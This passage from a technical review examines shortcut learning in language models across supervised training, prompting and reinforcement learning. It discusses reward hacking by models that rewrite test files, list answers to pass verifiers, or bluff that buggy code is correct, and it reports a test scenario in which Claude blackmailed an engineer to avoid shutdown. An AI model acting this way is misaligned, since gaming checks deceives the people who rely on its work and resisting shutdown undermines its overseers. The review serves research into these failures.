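They then added a cue to problems of the form (a ± b) × c → d × c → answer, modulo 38. The cue was a c of 0, 2 or 19, which reveals something about the answer before d is computed. They report more skipping when the cue is present, but their main text describes the share of unchanged answers as lower on these problems, which would mean less skipping by their own definition. Two other measures in the appendix support the conclusion that the cue increases skipping. With the cue, replacing the step changed the model's predictions less, and wrong steps led to right answers more often.

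Some of this difference would appear even in a model that never skipped a step, because replacing d with a random value sometimes leaves the correct product modulo 38 unchanged. The table shows how often this happens.

| c | Possible products | Product unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 19 | 0 or 19 | 50% |
| 2 | the 19 even numbers | 5% |
| Average of the three | | 52% |
| Average over all values of c | | 8% |

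A model that always used its written step would thus keep its answer about 52% of the time on cue problems and 8% of the time overall. The same arithmetic affects the other two measures. The evidence that cues cause step-skipping is therefore weaker than the evidence that noisy steps do. A cleaner test would replace d only with numbers that change the product. Both sets of evidence come from small models that write a single step and were trained without reinforcement learning, which could add a separate incentive to skip steps by rewarding skipped work.

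### Is limited depth a cause of shortcuts?

The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes depth as the main bottleneck for reasoning without written steps. If no accurate rule fits into a network's layers, training can only produce an inaccurate one, so limited depth is itself a cause of the shortcut. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) proves that for chains of lookups, such as finding the teacher of someone's neighbour, the number of layers must in the worst case grow in proportion to the number of lookups if the model's width and precision stay fixed. The proof assumes that where the model attends does not depend on whom the question is about.

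In many experiments, however, the network is probably deep enough to implement an accurate rule. Its limited depth still makes that rule less available, and the data and training method help determine whether the network learns it.

The clearest example comes from Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model to solve chains of equations modulo 23 without writing intermediate results. When the equations were always listed in the order needed to solve them, the model solved all new problems of up to five steps, 99% of those with six, and nearly 90% of those with seven. Tracing showed that it passed each result to the next step in later layers.

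The same kind of model, trained on equations in varied order, solved only about 40% of five-step problems, even when their equations were in order. It had learned to combine the numbers using the signs in front of them. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, this correctly gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4. The method fails for b = 3 − a, because subtracting a reverses the signs of the numbers inside it. On five-step problems in order, accuracy was 92% when no variable was subtracted, 20% when one was and 4% when two were.

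A shortage of counterexamples cannot explain this shortcut. A quarter of the later steps subtracted a variable, so about 68% of five-step problems contained at least one such step. The rule was still useful because it gave the right answer on about a third of five-step problems, compared with 4% for guessing among 23 numbers.

The number of layers does not fully explain it either. Twelve layers were enough for the ordered problems, and a 24-layer model trained from scratch did no better. Varied order requires more computation because the model has to find the next equation before using it, so the model may still have too few layers. More data did help. With up to 20 times as many problem templates, a pretrained 24-layer model's accuracy rose from 5% to 47% on ordered five-step problems in which every variable was subtracted.

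Lin and colleagues also tested chat models from 2024, which had to answer immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when both variables were subtracted.

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, compared transformers that have separate layers with one that repeats a single layer. The models were trained to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps. A seven-layer transformer and a single layer repeated once per swap both scored 100% on new problems of the same length. With 11 to 19 swaps, the seven-layer transformer scored 28.1% and the repeated layer scored 90.6%. A wider 12-layer transformer scored 38.1% with 11 to 19 swaps and 0% with 20 to 40.

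Combining 40 swaps in pairs takes six levels, so 12 layers should allow two layers per level. But the ten swaps used in training take only four levels, and the later layers were never trained to continue the pattern. The repeated layer avoids this problem because it uses the same weights at every step. It also runs for more sequential steps on longer problems, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of reusing weights from the benefit of added depth.

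Repetition alone was not enough. When each swap was a short sentence instead of a single token, and the model used absolute positions, the repeated layer still solved sequences of the training lengths but scored 0.3% on 11 to 19 swaps. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model that carried its state from each token to the next reached 97% on a similar task at eight times the training length, while a standard transformer scored under 1%.

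Adding layers has had mixed effects. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) reports that going from one to eight layers let transformers handle longer sequences on a non-solvable task, although some deeper models did worse than shallower ones because they were hard to train. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), models with 16 and 32 layers did no better than those with eight unless training included an extra corrective objective. More layers can also lead a model to skip written steps. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a five-layer model began to stop using the written step sooner than the three-layer one, probably because it could more easily do both operations at once.

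## Fine-tuning and prompts: which existing features a pretrained model uses

Most of the proofs so far assume that training starts from zero or small random weights, so the network has to build the core feature from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from a model that may already represent both the core feature and the shortcut. The idealised XOR calculation suggests that this could help the core feature overtake the shortcut sooner. At λ = 0.1, the core weight overtakes the shortcut after 18 units of time if it starts at 0.001, but after 7 if it starts at 0.1.

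A model can have a feature without using it, though. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) point out in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that earlier researchers could read who did what to whom from BERT's internal vectors with over 90% accuracy, yet the fine-tuned model failed on sentence pairs that swap subject and object.

### How easily each feature can be read

Lovering and colleagues proposed that whether a pretrained model uses the core feature or the shortcut depends on how easily it can extract one compared with the other. They measured ease of extraction separately for each feature, using the prequential method that Marty and colleagues later applied to images.

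Researchers built 20 small datasets for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. In one, the core feature was whether "ever" falls within the scope of a negation, as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned". The shortcut was whether the sentence contains a negation word at all, which wrongly accepts "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". They added counterexamples to the shortcut until the fine-tuned model made almost no errors.

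The easier the core feature was relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation ranged from −0.50 for GPT-2 to −0.82 for BERT. When the core feature was easier than the shortcut, models used it even without counterexamples.

Lovering and colleagues let all the weights change while they measured a feature, so they were measuring how fast the model fine-tunes on that feature alone. Measuring two features separately is useful for predicting which one the model will use when they compete, but it does not isolate what pretraining contributed. They also say they have not shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature.

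Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on examples that fitted both a grammatical rule, such as "the main verb is in the -ing form", and a surface rule, such as "the sentence contains *the*". The test sentences followed only the grammatical rule.

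| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partly at 0% |

Even models with little pretraining could learn most of the grammatical rules when no surface rule competed. They needed far more text before they preferred those rules, and RoBERTa-base still chose the surface rule much of the time. (It had also read a wider mix of text than the others, so quantity was not the only difference.)

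Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining first teaches a model to represent features, and only much later which ones matter. These two kinds of learning may be less separate than they suggest. Accuracy on the single-rule tests was already near its ceiling, so it could not show whether more pretraining kept making the grammatical rules quicker to learn. If it did, that could be enough, by the measure of Lovering and colleagues, to change which rules the model prefers.

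### What later work adds

Both studies used small models and artificial sentences, and treated fine-tuning as training a classifier. Their main idea has held up better than their specific thresholds. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) controlled how often a token relevant to the later task appeared in pretraining. When the token had appeared often enough, the fine-tuned model did not rely on the spurious correlation. This is closer to causal evidence because the study changed the pretraining data directly.

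Pretraining can also supply the shortcut. In a linear model, the gradient on a feature's weight is proportional to the feature's value. If a feature is absent from every fine-tuning example, its value is zero and its pretrained weight never changes. *LEVI* (2024) uses this argument to explain why clean fine-tuning data may leave an inherited shortcut in place. Features in a language model share weights, so the shortcut would probably shift a little, but nothing in the data would consistently weaken it.

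In larger models, fine-tuning may pick up a feature much broader than a word. Training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as shortcut learning. A model had written the insecure code under instructions to hide the flaws as a malicious actor would, so every example combined the coding task with a malicious persona already available from pretraining. When earlier researchers presented the same code as educational, the broad misalignment did not appear.

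Their theory splits each example's gradient into a persona part and a task part. The persona part always points in the same direction, while the task part is spread over many directions, such as different kinds of security flaw. With enough data, the overlap between the main direction of the total weight change and the persona's direction is at least about

1 − 2m/(a√r),

where a is the average size of the persona gradient, m is the size of the average task gradient, and r is the number of directions the task occupies. If a is five times m and r is 25, the overlap is at least 0.92. The theorem assumes that a is much larger than m. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues justify this by arguing that the persona surprises the model more than the task does, but they do not derive it.

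To test the theory, they fine-tuned a model once, found the main direction of each weight change, and started again, removing that direction from every gradient. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the improvement on the task. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment fell about fivefold. This is good evidence that a shared direction in the weights carries the unwanted behaviour, but weaker evidence that the direction is a persona, since the method would remove any strong feature that the training examples share.

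### Does the fine-tuning method matter?

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of fine-tuning Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good responses. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) raises the probability of the better response in a pair relative to the worse one. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) trains a model on individual responses marked as good or bad.

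The researchers planted cues in either 10% or 90% of the training data. For example, good answers to questions about a document might contain an irrelevant date that bad answers lacked. No method was consistently the most robust. On several of the document tasks, SFT often scored 40 to 48% and the preference methods 30 to 34%, but the preference methods did better on arithmetic. Raising the share of data with cues from 10% to 90% sometimes lowered accuracy, as when every planted good answer was "no answer", but arithmetic accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

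We can infer little about λ from these results. The design included no deliberate counterexamples, so the two levels differ mainly in how often the cue occurred, not in how often it misled. The cue was also usually in the response rather than the question, so a model could learn to add a date to every answer and still get the answers right. Accuracy therefore does not directly measure how much the model relied on the cue.

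The training prompt can also change what a model learns. In one experiment from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which reviews that mentioned ambience had higher ratings. Some training prompts told the model to give such reviews a higher score. When the researchers reversed the correlation at test time, the model trained with this instruction did much better than one trained without it. One possible reason is that the instruction already produced the higher score, which left less gradient for learning the link in the weights. Gradient starvation would then have limited how much the model learned the shortcut.

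### Safety training that does not carry over

Anthropic found a related problem when it trained Claude models to behave well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations where they could misbehave, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant never misbehaved, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger dataset of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

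The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like situations. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate automated audit of its behaviour, whereas training on test-like situations had not reduced misalignment in such audits.

Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Training on similar conversations without the rewriting left the misbehaviour rate at 19%, so the change of setting alone does not explain the result.

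Kutasov and colleagues describe the model trained on test-like situations as generalising poorly out of distribution, not as having learned a shortcut. They attribute the original misbehaviour mainly to gaps in safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, probably from science fiction. On this account, the model misbehaved because it had learned too little about these situations, rather than because it had learned a wrong rule for them.

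To show that a shortcut was involved, researchers would have to find a cue in the training situations that triggered the good behaviour, then test the model where that cue was missing or misleading. In one experiment that comes close to this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. But this was the model before the additional training, and its misbehaviour rate was still high under its own name. The published results therefore show narrow generalisation, and a shortcut is only one possible cause.

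### Cues copied from a prompt

A prompt does not change a model's weights, so feature suppression cannot occur when the model picks up a cue from solved examples in the prompt, although it may have shaped the model earlier.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models prompts containing four labelled reviews and added a trigger to the examples with one label. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They added the same trigger to test reviews with the opposite label. On one set of film reviews, GPT-2 large's accuracy fell from 63% to 22%, well below chance, so it was evidently using the trigger to choose the label. Adding triggers to the examples but not to the test reviews usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points.

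Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. Their results for OPT, a family of models from Meta, only partly support this. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost.

| Parameters | Film reviews, word | Film reviews, sentence | Product reviews, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 5.8 | 21.8 | 49.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.8 | 27.4 | 58.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.5 | 23.6 | 49.2 |
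| 13 billion | 20.6 | 33.7 | 34.6 |

The largest model lost the most on film reviews but the least on product reviews with the sentence trigger. The Shortcut Suite results were similarly mixed. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, also found large differences between GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 models on tasks that require sensitivity to syntax.

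A person can usually still tell what task is intended when a prompt contains an unusual trigger. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) studied ambiguous prompts instead. It gave a base and an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model 16 examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, then tested cases where the features disagreed. On sentiment tasks, both models generally followed sentiment rather than features such as length or punctuation. On MultiNLI and a question-answering task, the base model tended to favor surface features such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned model favored the intended task.

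### Inferring the task or matching a pattern

One explanation is that the model infers which task the examples most likely come from. In the language of probability,

p(rule | examples) ∝ p(rule) × p(labels | inputs, rule).

If two rules fit the examples equally well, the last factor is the same for both, so the choice depends on p(rule), which reflects earlier training. This fits Si and colleagues' results, since instruction tuning could have made the intended tasks more probable. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) provides evidence that models can learn to behave this way. It reports that models trained on mixtures of tasks behave like a weighted average of Bayesian predictors.

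Another theoretical account, *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026), treats solved examples as a way to identify a hidden task. But it assumes that the task best supported by each example is the one the user intends, which rules out shortcuts.

Inference explains the trigger experiments less well. Suppose a prompt has eight examples, four for each label, and someone places triggers at random. One trigger would land on a positive example half the time, but four would land on exactly the four positive examples only once in 70 tries. Four triggers are therefore much stronger evidence of a rule than one. Yet Tang and colleagues found that a trigger in one of the eight examples caused a larger drop than triggers in half of them.

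Counterexamples in the prompt also have less effect than they would under Bayesian inference. If one label in ten is wrong, each counterexample should multiply the odds against the shortcut by nine, so four should multiply them by more than 6,000. When Si and colleagues included examples that supported only the intended feature, the base model's use of that feature rose from 40% to 52%, averaged over tasks other than sentiment. The effect may have been limited partly because this model could not do some of the tasks well.

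Alternatively, pretraining may have built mechanisms that match the question to earlier text and copy what went with it, whether or not the match is relevant. Induction heads are one example. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that blocking the usual attention pattern in 1% of these heads hurt Llama-3-8B's performance. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes "reader" heads that attend to matching examples. Each head's total attention to those examples is roughly fixed, so each example gets less when there are more matches. That could explain why one trigger is about as effective as several, but not why one would be more effective.

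The most direct evidence comes from attempts to train models not to follow cues. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, by four different methods, to answer multiple-choice questions the same way with and without cues such as "I believe the answer is B". They also tested other cues, including solved examples with wrong labels.

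All four methods made the models follow the trained cue less, but correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This follows from the training objective, which a model can satisfy by ignoring the cue. The improvement also depended on the cue's position, which makes it somewhat like a shortcut itself. Training always put the cue before the question, and two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the errors when the cue came at the end of the prompt.

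A few attention heads carried the cue to the answer both before and after this training. Gupta and colleagues corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining errors by resetting those heads to their values on a prompt without the cue. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The same team had reported in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) that these heads already carry cues after pretraining, and that later training changes when and how strongly they act.

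These findings favour the built-in mechanism for arbitrary cues, at least in small models. They do not rule out task inference, because attention heads could approximate it. A mechanism that pretraining has tuned to ordinary text could estimate the odds almost correctly for a familiar task but very badly for a prompt in which each positive review ends with a strange sentence.

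## Reinforcement learning: shortcuts to reward

Pretraining and fine-tuning give a model text to imitate, so every example contains the right continuation even if the model would never have produced it. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from outputs it writes itself. When the verifier that scores these outputs is a program, such as a set of tests for code, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

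Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely, and answers below it less likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Researchers also call a reward-hacking shortcut an *exploit*. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) constructs tasks in which the best exploit earns more than any honest solution. An exploit can also spread when its maximum reward is the same as an honest solution's, if it reaches that maximum more often.

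### How an exploit spreads

Suppose a model answers a coding prompt in one of two ways. An honest attempt passes the tests half the time, and an exploit, such as rewriting the tests, always passes. The model starts out using the exploit 1% of the time.

A batch of 1,000 answers then contains about 10 exploits and 990 honest attempts, of which 495 pass. The average reward is 0.505. Each exploit scores 0.495 above that average, while the honest attempts score 0.005 below it on average. Training makes the exploit more likely, so the next batch contains more exploits to learn from.

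Let x be the probability of the exploit, r_E and r_H the reward rates of the exploit and the honest attempt, and η the step size. In a model with only these two strategies, each step changes the log-odds of the exploit by about

η · x(1 − x) · (r_E − r_H).

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation of this form for GRPO, with an extra factor for the spread of the rewards, and compares it to natural selection. The table shows how many steps the exploit takes to reach 50% if it always earns reward and η is 1.

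| Starting probability of the exploit | Honest attempts succeed 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 27 | 133 |
| 1% | 135 | 216 | 1,082 |
| 0.1% | 1,266 | 2,026 | 10,128 |

Making the exploit ten times rarer multiplies the delay by eight or nine. In the idealised XOR calculation, making the core feature's initial weight a thousand times smaller only doubled its delay. Rarity therefore delays learning much more when the model has to sample its own examples. Progress is also slowest at the start. With a starting probability of 1% and an honest success rate of 50%, nearly half of the 216 steps pass before the exploit's probability reaches 2%, so a run can show little sign of the exploit for a long time.

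If the model starts with zero probability of producing the exploit, the exploit never appears. Similarly, Rad and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce a correct solution that the model never produces.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's starting point matters. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could edit both the puzzle file and the test file. Of eight instruction-tuned models, only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

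The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at first, but by the end of reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B cheated on over 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, so a few demonstrations are not always enough to produce cheating. When Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples from 5% to 20% in a dataset of fixed size, a larger share generally led to earlier cheating, as the equation predicts.

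### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

The cheating model in these puzzles tampers with the test, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies an exploit that doesn't alter the verifier. A model reads descriptions of several trains, some travelling east and some west, and has to write a logical rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A simple verifier checks whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the problem.

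A model can pass this check by listing the answers: train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound, and so on. GPT-5 mini did this openly on one problem. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a general rule but only named particular cars.

Helff and colleagues detect such answers by checking the same output again after renaming all the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works, but a statement about "train0" fails because nothing has that name any more. The test needs only the model's final output, so it also works on models whose weights and reasoning are private. But it would miss some shortcuts, such as a list that identifies each train by its combination of colours and loads, because renaming doesn't change those.

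The benchmark has 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of complexity. The table gives results for the 250 hardest.

| Model | Found a real rule | Passed only by a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% |

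Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5 nano produced about three quarters of them. More reasoning led GPT-5 mini to produce more shortcuts but also many more real rules.

Every model that took shortcuts had, as far as is known, been trained with RLVR, and none of the models without it took any. But two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took none, and Helff and colleagues had to make assumptions about how OpenAI trained its models, so the comparison is at best suggestive evidence that RLVR leads to shortcuts.

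Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each, one with the simple verifier and one with a verifier that renames the objects. For the model trained with the simple verifier, rewards from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. Then the simple verifier's reward kept climbing while the renaming verifier's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the model trained with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The choice of reward can therefore cause this shortcut, although one run per verifier doesn't show how reliably it does so.

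### What a training record cannot reveal

Three theories from September and November 2026 try to predict when such exploits grow. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let a be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. If training follows the exact gradient of a in very small steps, the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers changes at the rate

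a(1 − a) · [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·|s_H − s_G|²].

Here s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions of weight change that most increase the log-probability of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers, respectively. The first term is positive if favouring correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. The second is never negative and grows with q, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common. In one simulation, the share of correct answers rose throughout when hacks started at 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when they started at 50%.

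They also proved that no method can detect hacks from the training record alone. Two tasks can have the same prompts and the same verifier, even though all accepted answers are correct in one task and some are wrong in the other. The model receives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. A method that uses only this record cannot tell the tasks apart, or guarantee fewer hacks without risking a loss of correct answers. A person who reads "train0 is eastbound" can recognise the exploit because they know the intended task, which the record does not contain.

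Moya and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2-0.5B to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers fully checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct each update, 95.2% of answers were correct.

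The experiment confirms the feedback, but it does not show that a model can discover an exploit on its own. Each prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass, and the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were hacks.

### When bluffing pays

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. No finite set of tests can confirm the answer "correct". The model receives a reward of r for a valid counterexample and b for answering "correct", which is not checked, so it receives b even when the program is buggy.

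If the model's counterexamples are valid with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. The simplest prediction is therefore that honesty survives if

pr/b > 1.

One of their code models had a p of 0.735 before reinforcement learning. If the reward for a valid counterexample is 1, bluffing should earn more once the reward for "correct" exceeds about 0.74.

This is the two-strategy example, but the honest success rate p can now change. A checker rewards only valid counterexamples, so the model gets better at finding them. If p rises enough before honest attempts disappear, they become more common again. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate. On a set of logic puzzles with pr/b initially at 0.95, the share of honest answers fell and then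 recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs with the checker, but collapsed in all four runs with the lottery.

Correct programs complicate the prediction because training on them teaches the model to answer "correct", which also makes it more likely to give that answer on buggy programs. The full condition for a single step to increase honesty is p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ measures this side effect and p̃ is p averaged over the problems on which the model still gives both answers. Because κ is large at first and shrinks during training, the model's honesty should fall before it recovers in runs just above the threshold.

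The spillover also works in the other direction. With pr/b at 3, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before reinforcement learning. Increasing the reward for honest answers can therefore make models worse at recognizing correct programs.

The researchers tested the simple rule in seven settings, on language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, and some runs slightly below 1 survived. Before one set of runs finished, they recorded a forecast that each of the three runs with the checker had a 4 to 13% chance of recovery. None recovered fully. This is the best-tested of the three theories, although many settings had only one run close to the threshold on each side. Applying the theory requires knowing in advance which two answers compete, and the researchers themselves set the reward for bluffing.

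### The same wrong answer on many prompts

Both theories allow an update on one answer to affect others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines this effect between prompts. It starts from a known result for training with a penalty on moving away from the original model. At the optimum, answers the verifier accepts become more likely, but on each prompt the ratio of accepted wrong answers to correct ones stays the same.

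Actual training departs from this because all prompts share the same weights. Let V be the average reward, and suppose a share u of prompts accept a particular wrong answer. On those prompts, the answer scores 1 − V above average. On the rest, it scores V below average. If the model gives this answer equally often on every prompt, and each prompt affects the others equally, the total push is proportional to

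u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

When V is 0.6, training lowers the probability of a wrong answer that is accepted on 10% of prompts and raises the probability of one that is accepted on 90%. Once V reaches 0.95, training lowers both. In general, u has to be weighted by how often the model gives the answer on each prompt and how strongly the prompts affect one another. This effect is one of several of similar size, so it indicates a direction but does not predict the final rate of hacking.

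Li and colleagues tested the theory on a transformer with 101,706 parameters and 64 multiplication problems. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. This share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem. When one wrong answer was accepted for all the problems, the share ended at 16.0%, too close to the starting value to count as a clear increase. At three times the learning rate, however, it rose by about 60 percentage points. The share no longer depended on u when each problem had its own copy of the network.

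They have not tested the theory on a language model, but the theory suggests why earlier results conflict. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter code model using either weak tests or much more thorough ones. After 400 steps, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new problems. The share of rewarded programs that failed the thorough tests didn't grow. On most of the problems where such errors persisted, the model had already made the same mistake before this training.

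Editing the test file works on every puzzle in *Countdown-Code*, whereas the wrong programs that weak tests accept vary from problem to problem. This difference only partly fits the theory of Li and colleagues. Under their theory, training should suppress scattered errors, but Zhang found that these errors persisted.

### Which parts of the supervised account carry over

The counterpart of λ is the share of an exploit's uses that the verifier rejects, 1 − r_E. In the supervised proofs, the core feature is always right, so even a few counterexamples count against the shortcut. In reinforcement learning, however, the model may fail at the task even when it uses an honest strategy. An exploit that fails 40% of the time would have a very high λ, yet it is rewarded more often than an honest strategy that fails half the time. A harder task lowers the honest success rate and may leave the exploit's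 unchanged, which could explain why shortcuts were concentrated on the harder training problems.

Availability corresponds to the probability that the model samples the exploit at the start of training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained models to add decimals, using a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off below that reached by training with an accurate verifier. When the word was "python", the model began to write code and make up the code's output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

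They then tried many three-token phrases. Phrases that were common at the start had large effects, whose direction depended on whether the accompanying behaviour helped or hurt the arithmetic. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers mostly disappeared. The starting probability therefore has to be that of a whole pattern of behaviour, because the phrase alone does not determine what the model will learn.

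When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, almost every answer earned reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) similarly reports that rewards based only on the outcome saturated within a few steps and left training without a useful signal.

This kind of suppression can be harder to escape than suppression in supervised learning. A fixed dataset keeps supplying counterexamples at the rate λ, whatever the model has learned. In reinforcement learning, a model that uses an exploit 99% of the time produces an alternative in only about 8% of groups of eight answers. Egashira and colleagues found that using an accurate verifier on one step in ten turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required accurate rewards on every second step.

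### Exploits that the model can recognise

The analogy is weakest when a model can say what the task is and still exploits the verifier. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code, although they disavowed such strategies when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR's results for several versions of one prompt. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original wording, 80% with "Please do not cheat", and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer had probably intended. All the rates are multiples of five, so there may have been few runs, but the instructions did not stop the behaviour.

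*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents used them. In 404 of the runs, the agent identified the shortcut in its text or questioned whether the method was valid. In 291, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. Experiments on unfaithful written reasoning have shown that such text is imperfect evidence of what produced the behaviour.

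A model can also represent the right answer without reporting it. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activity before reinforcement learning. It still gave the two kinds of logic puzzle clearly different scores in ten models that had since collapsed into bluffing on them. Supervised models can also represent a core feature without using it, as BERT did for who did what to whom. So a failure to learn what the task was does not explain these exploits.

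A model's ability to understand the verifier also changes the availability of exploits. A model that can read a test file and work out how to pass it may produce an exploit it has never used before. The probability of that exploit then depends on the prompt, the tools and the amount of reasoning, so counting exploits in earlier samples is not enough to estimate it.

### Should one theory cover both?

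Consider a question with two possible answers, where the model gives the right one with probability P. The cross-entropy gradient on the margin between the two answers' logits has size 1 − P. In reinforcement learning, if the right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the average policy gradient on that margin is P(1 − P). The extra factor P is the probability that the model samples the right answer.

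At P = 0.001, the first is 0.999 and the second about 0.001, so a confident mistake produces the largest gradient in supervised training and almost none in reinforcement learning. One theory could cover both cases by specifying where the training examples come from. Much of the mathematics is already shared. Li and colleagues, for instance, adapted their account of how prompts affect one another partly from earlier work on fine-tuning.

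Such a theory would take the exploit's starting probability as given. Predicting that probability requires explaining how a model uses its knowledge of the task and the verifier to devise a strategy. None of the three theories includes such an explanation, and the supervised proofs don't require one because their data already contain the cue.

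## What a full explanation must cover and which experiments would decide

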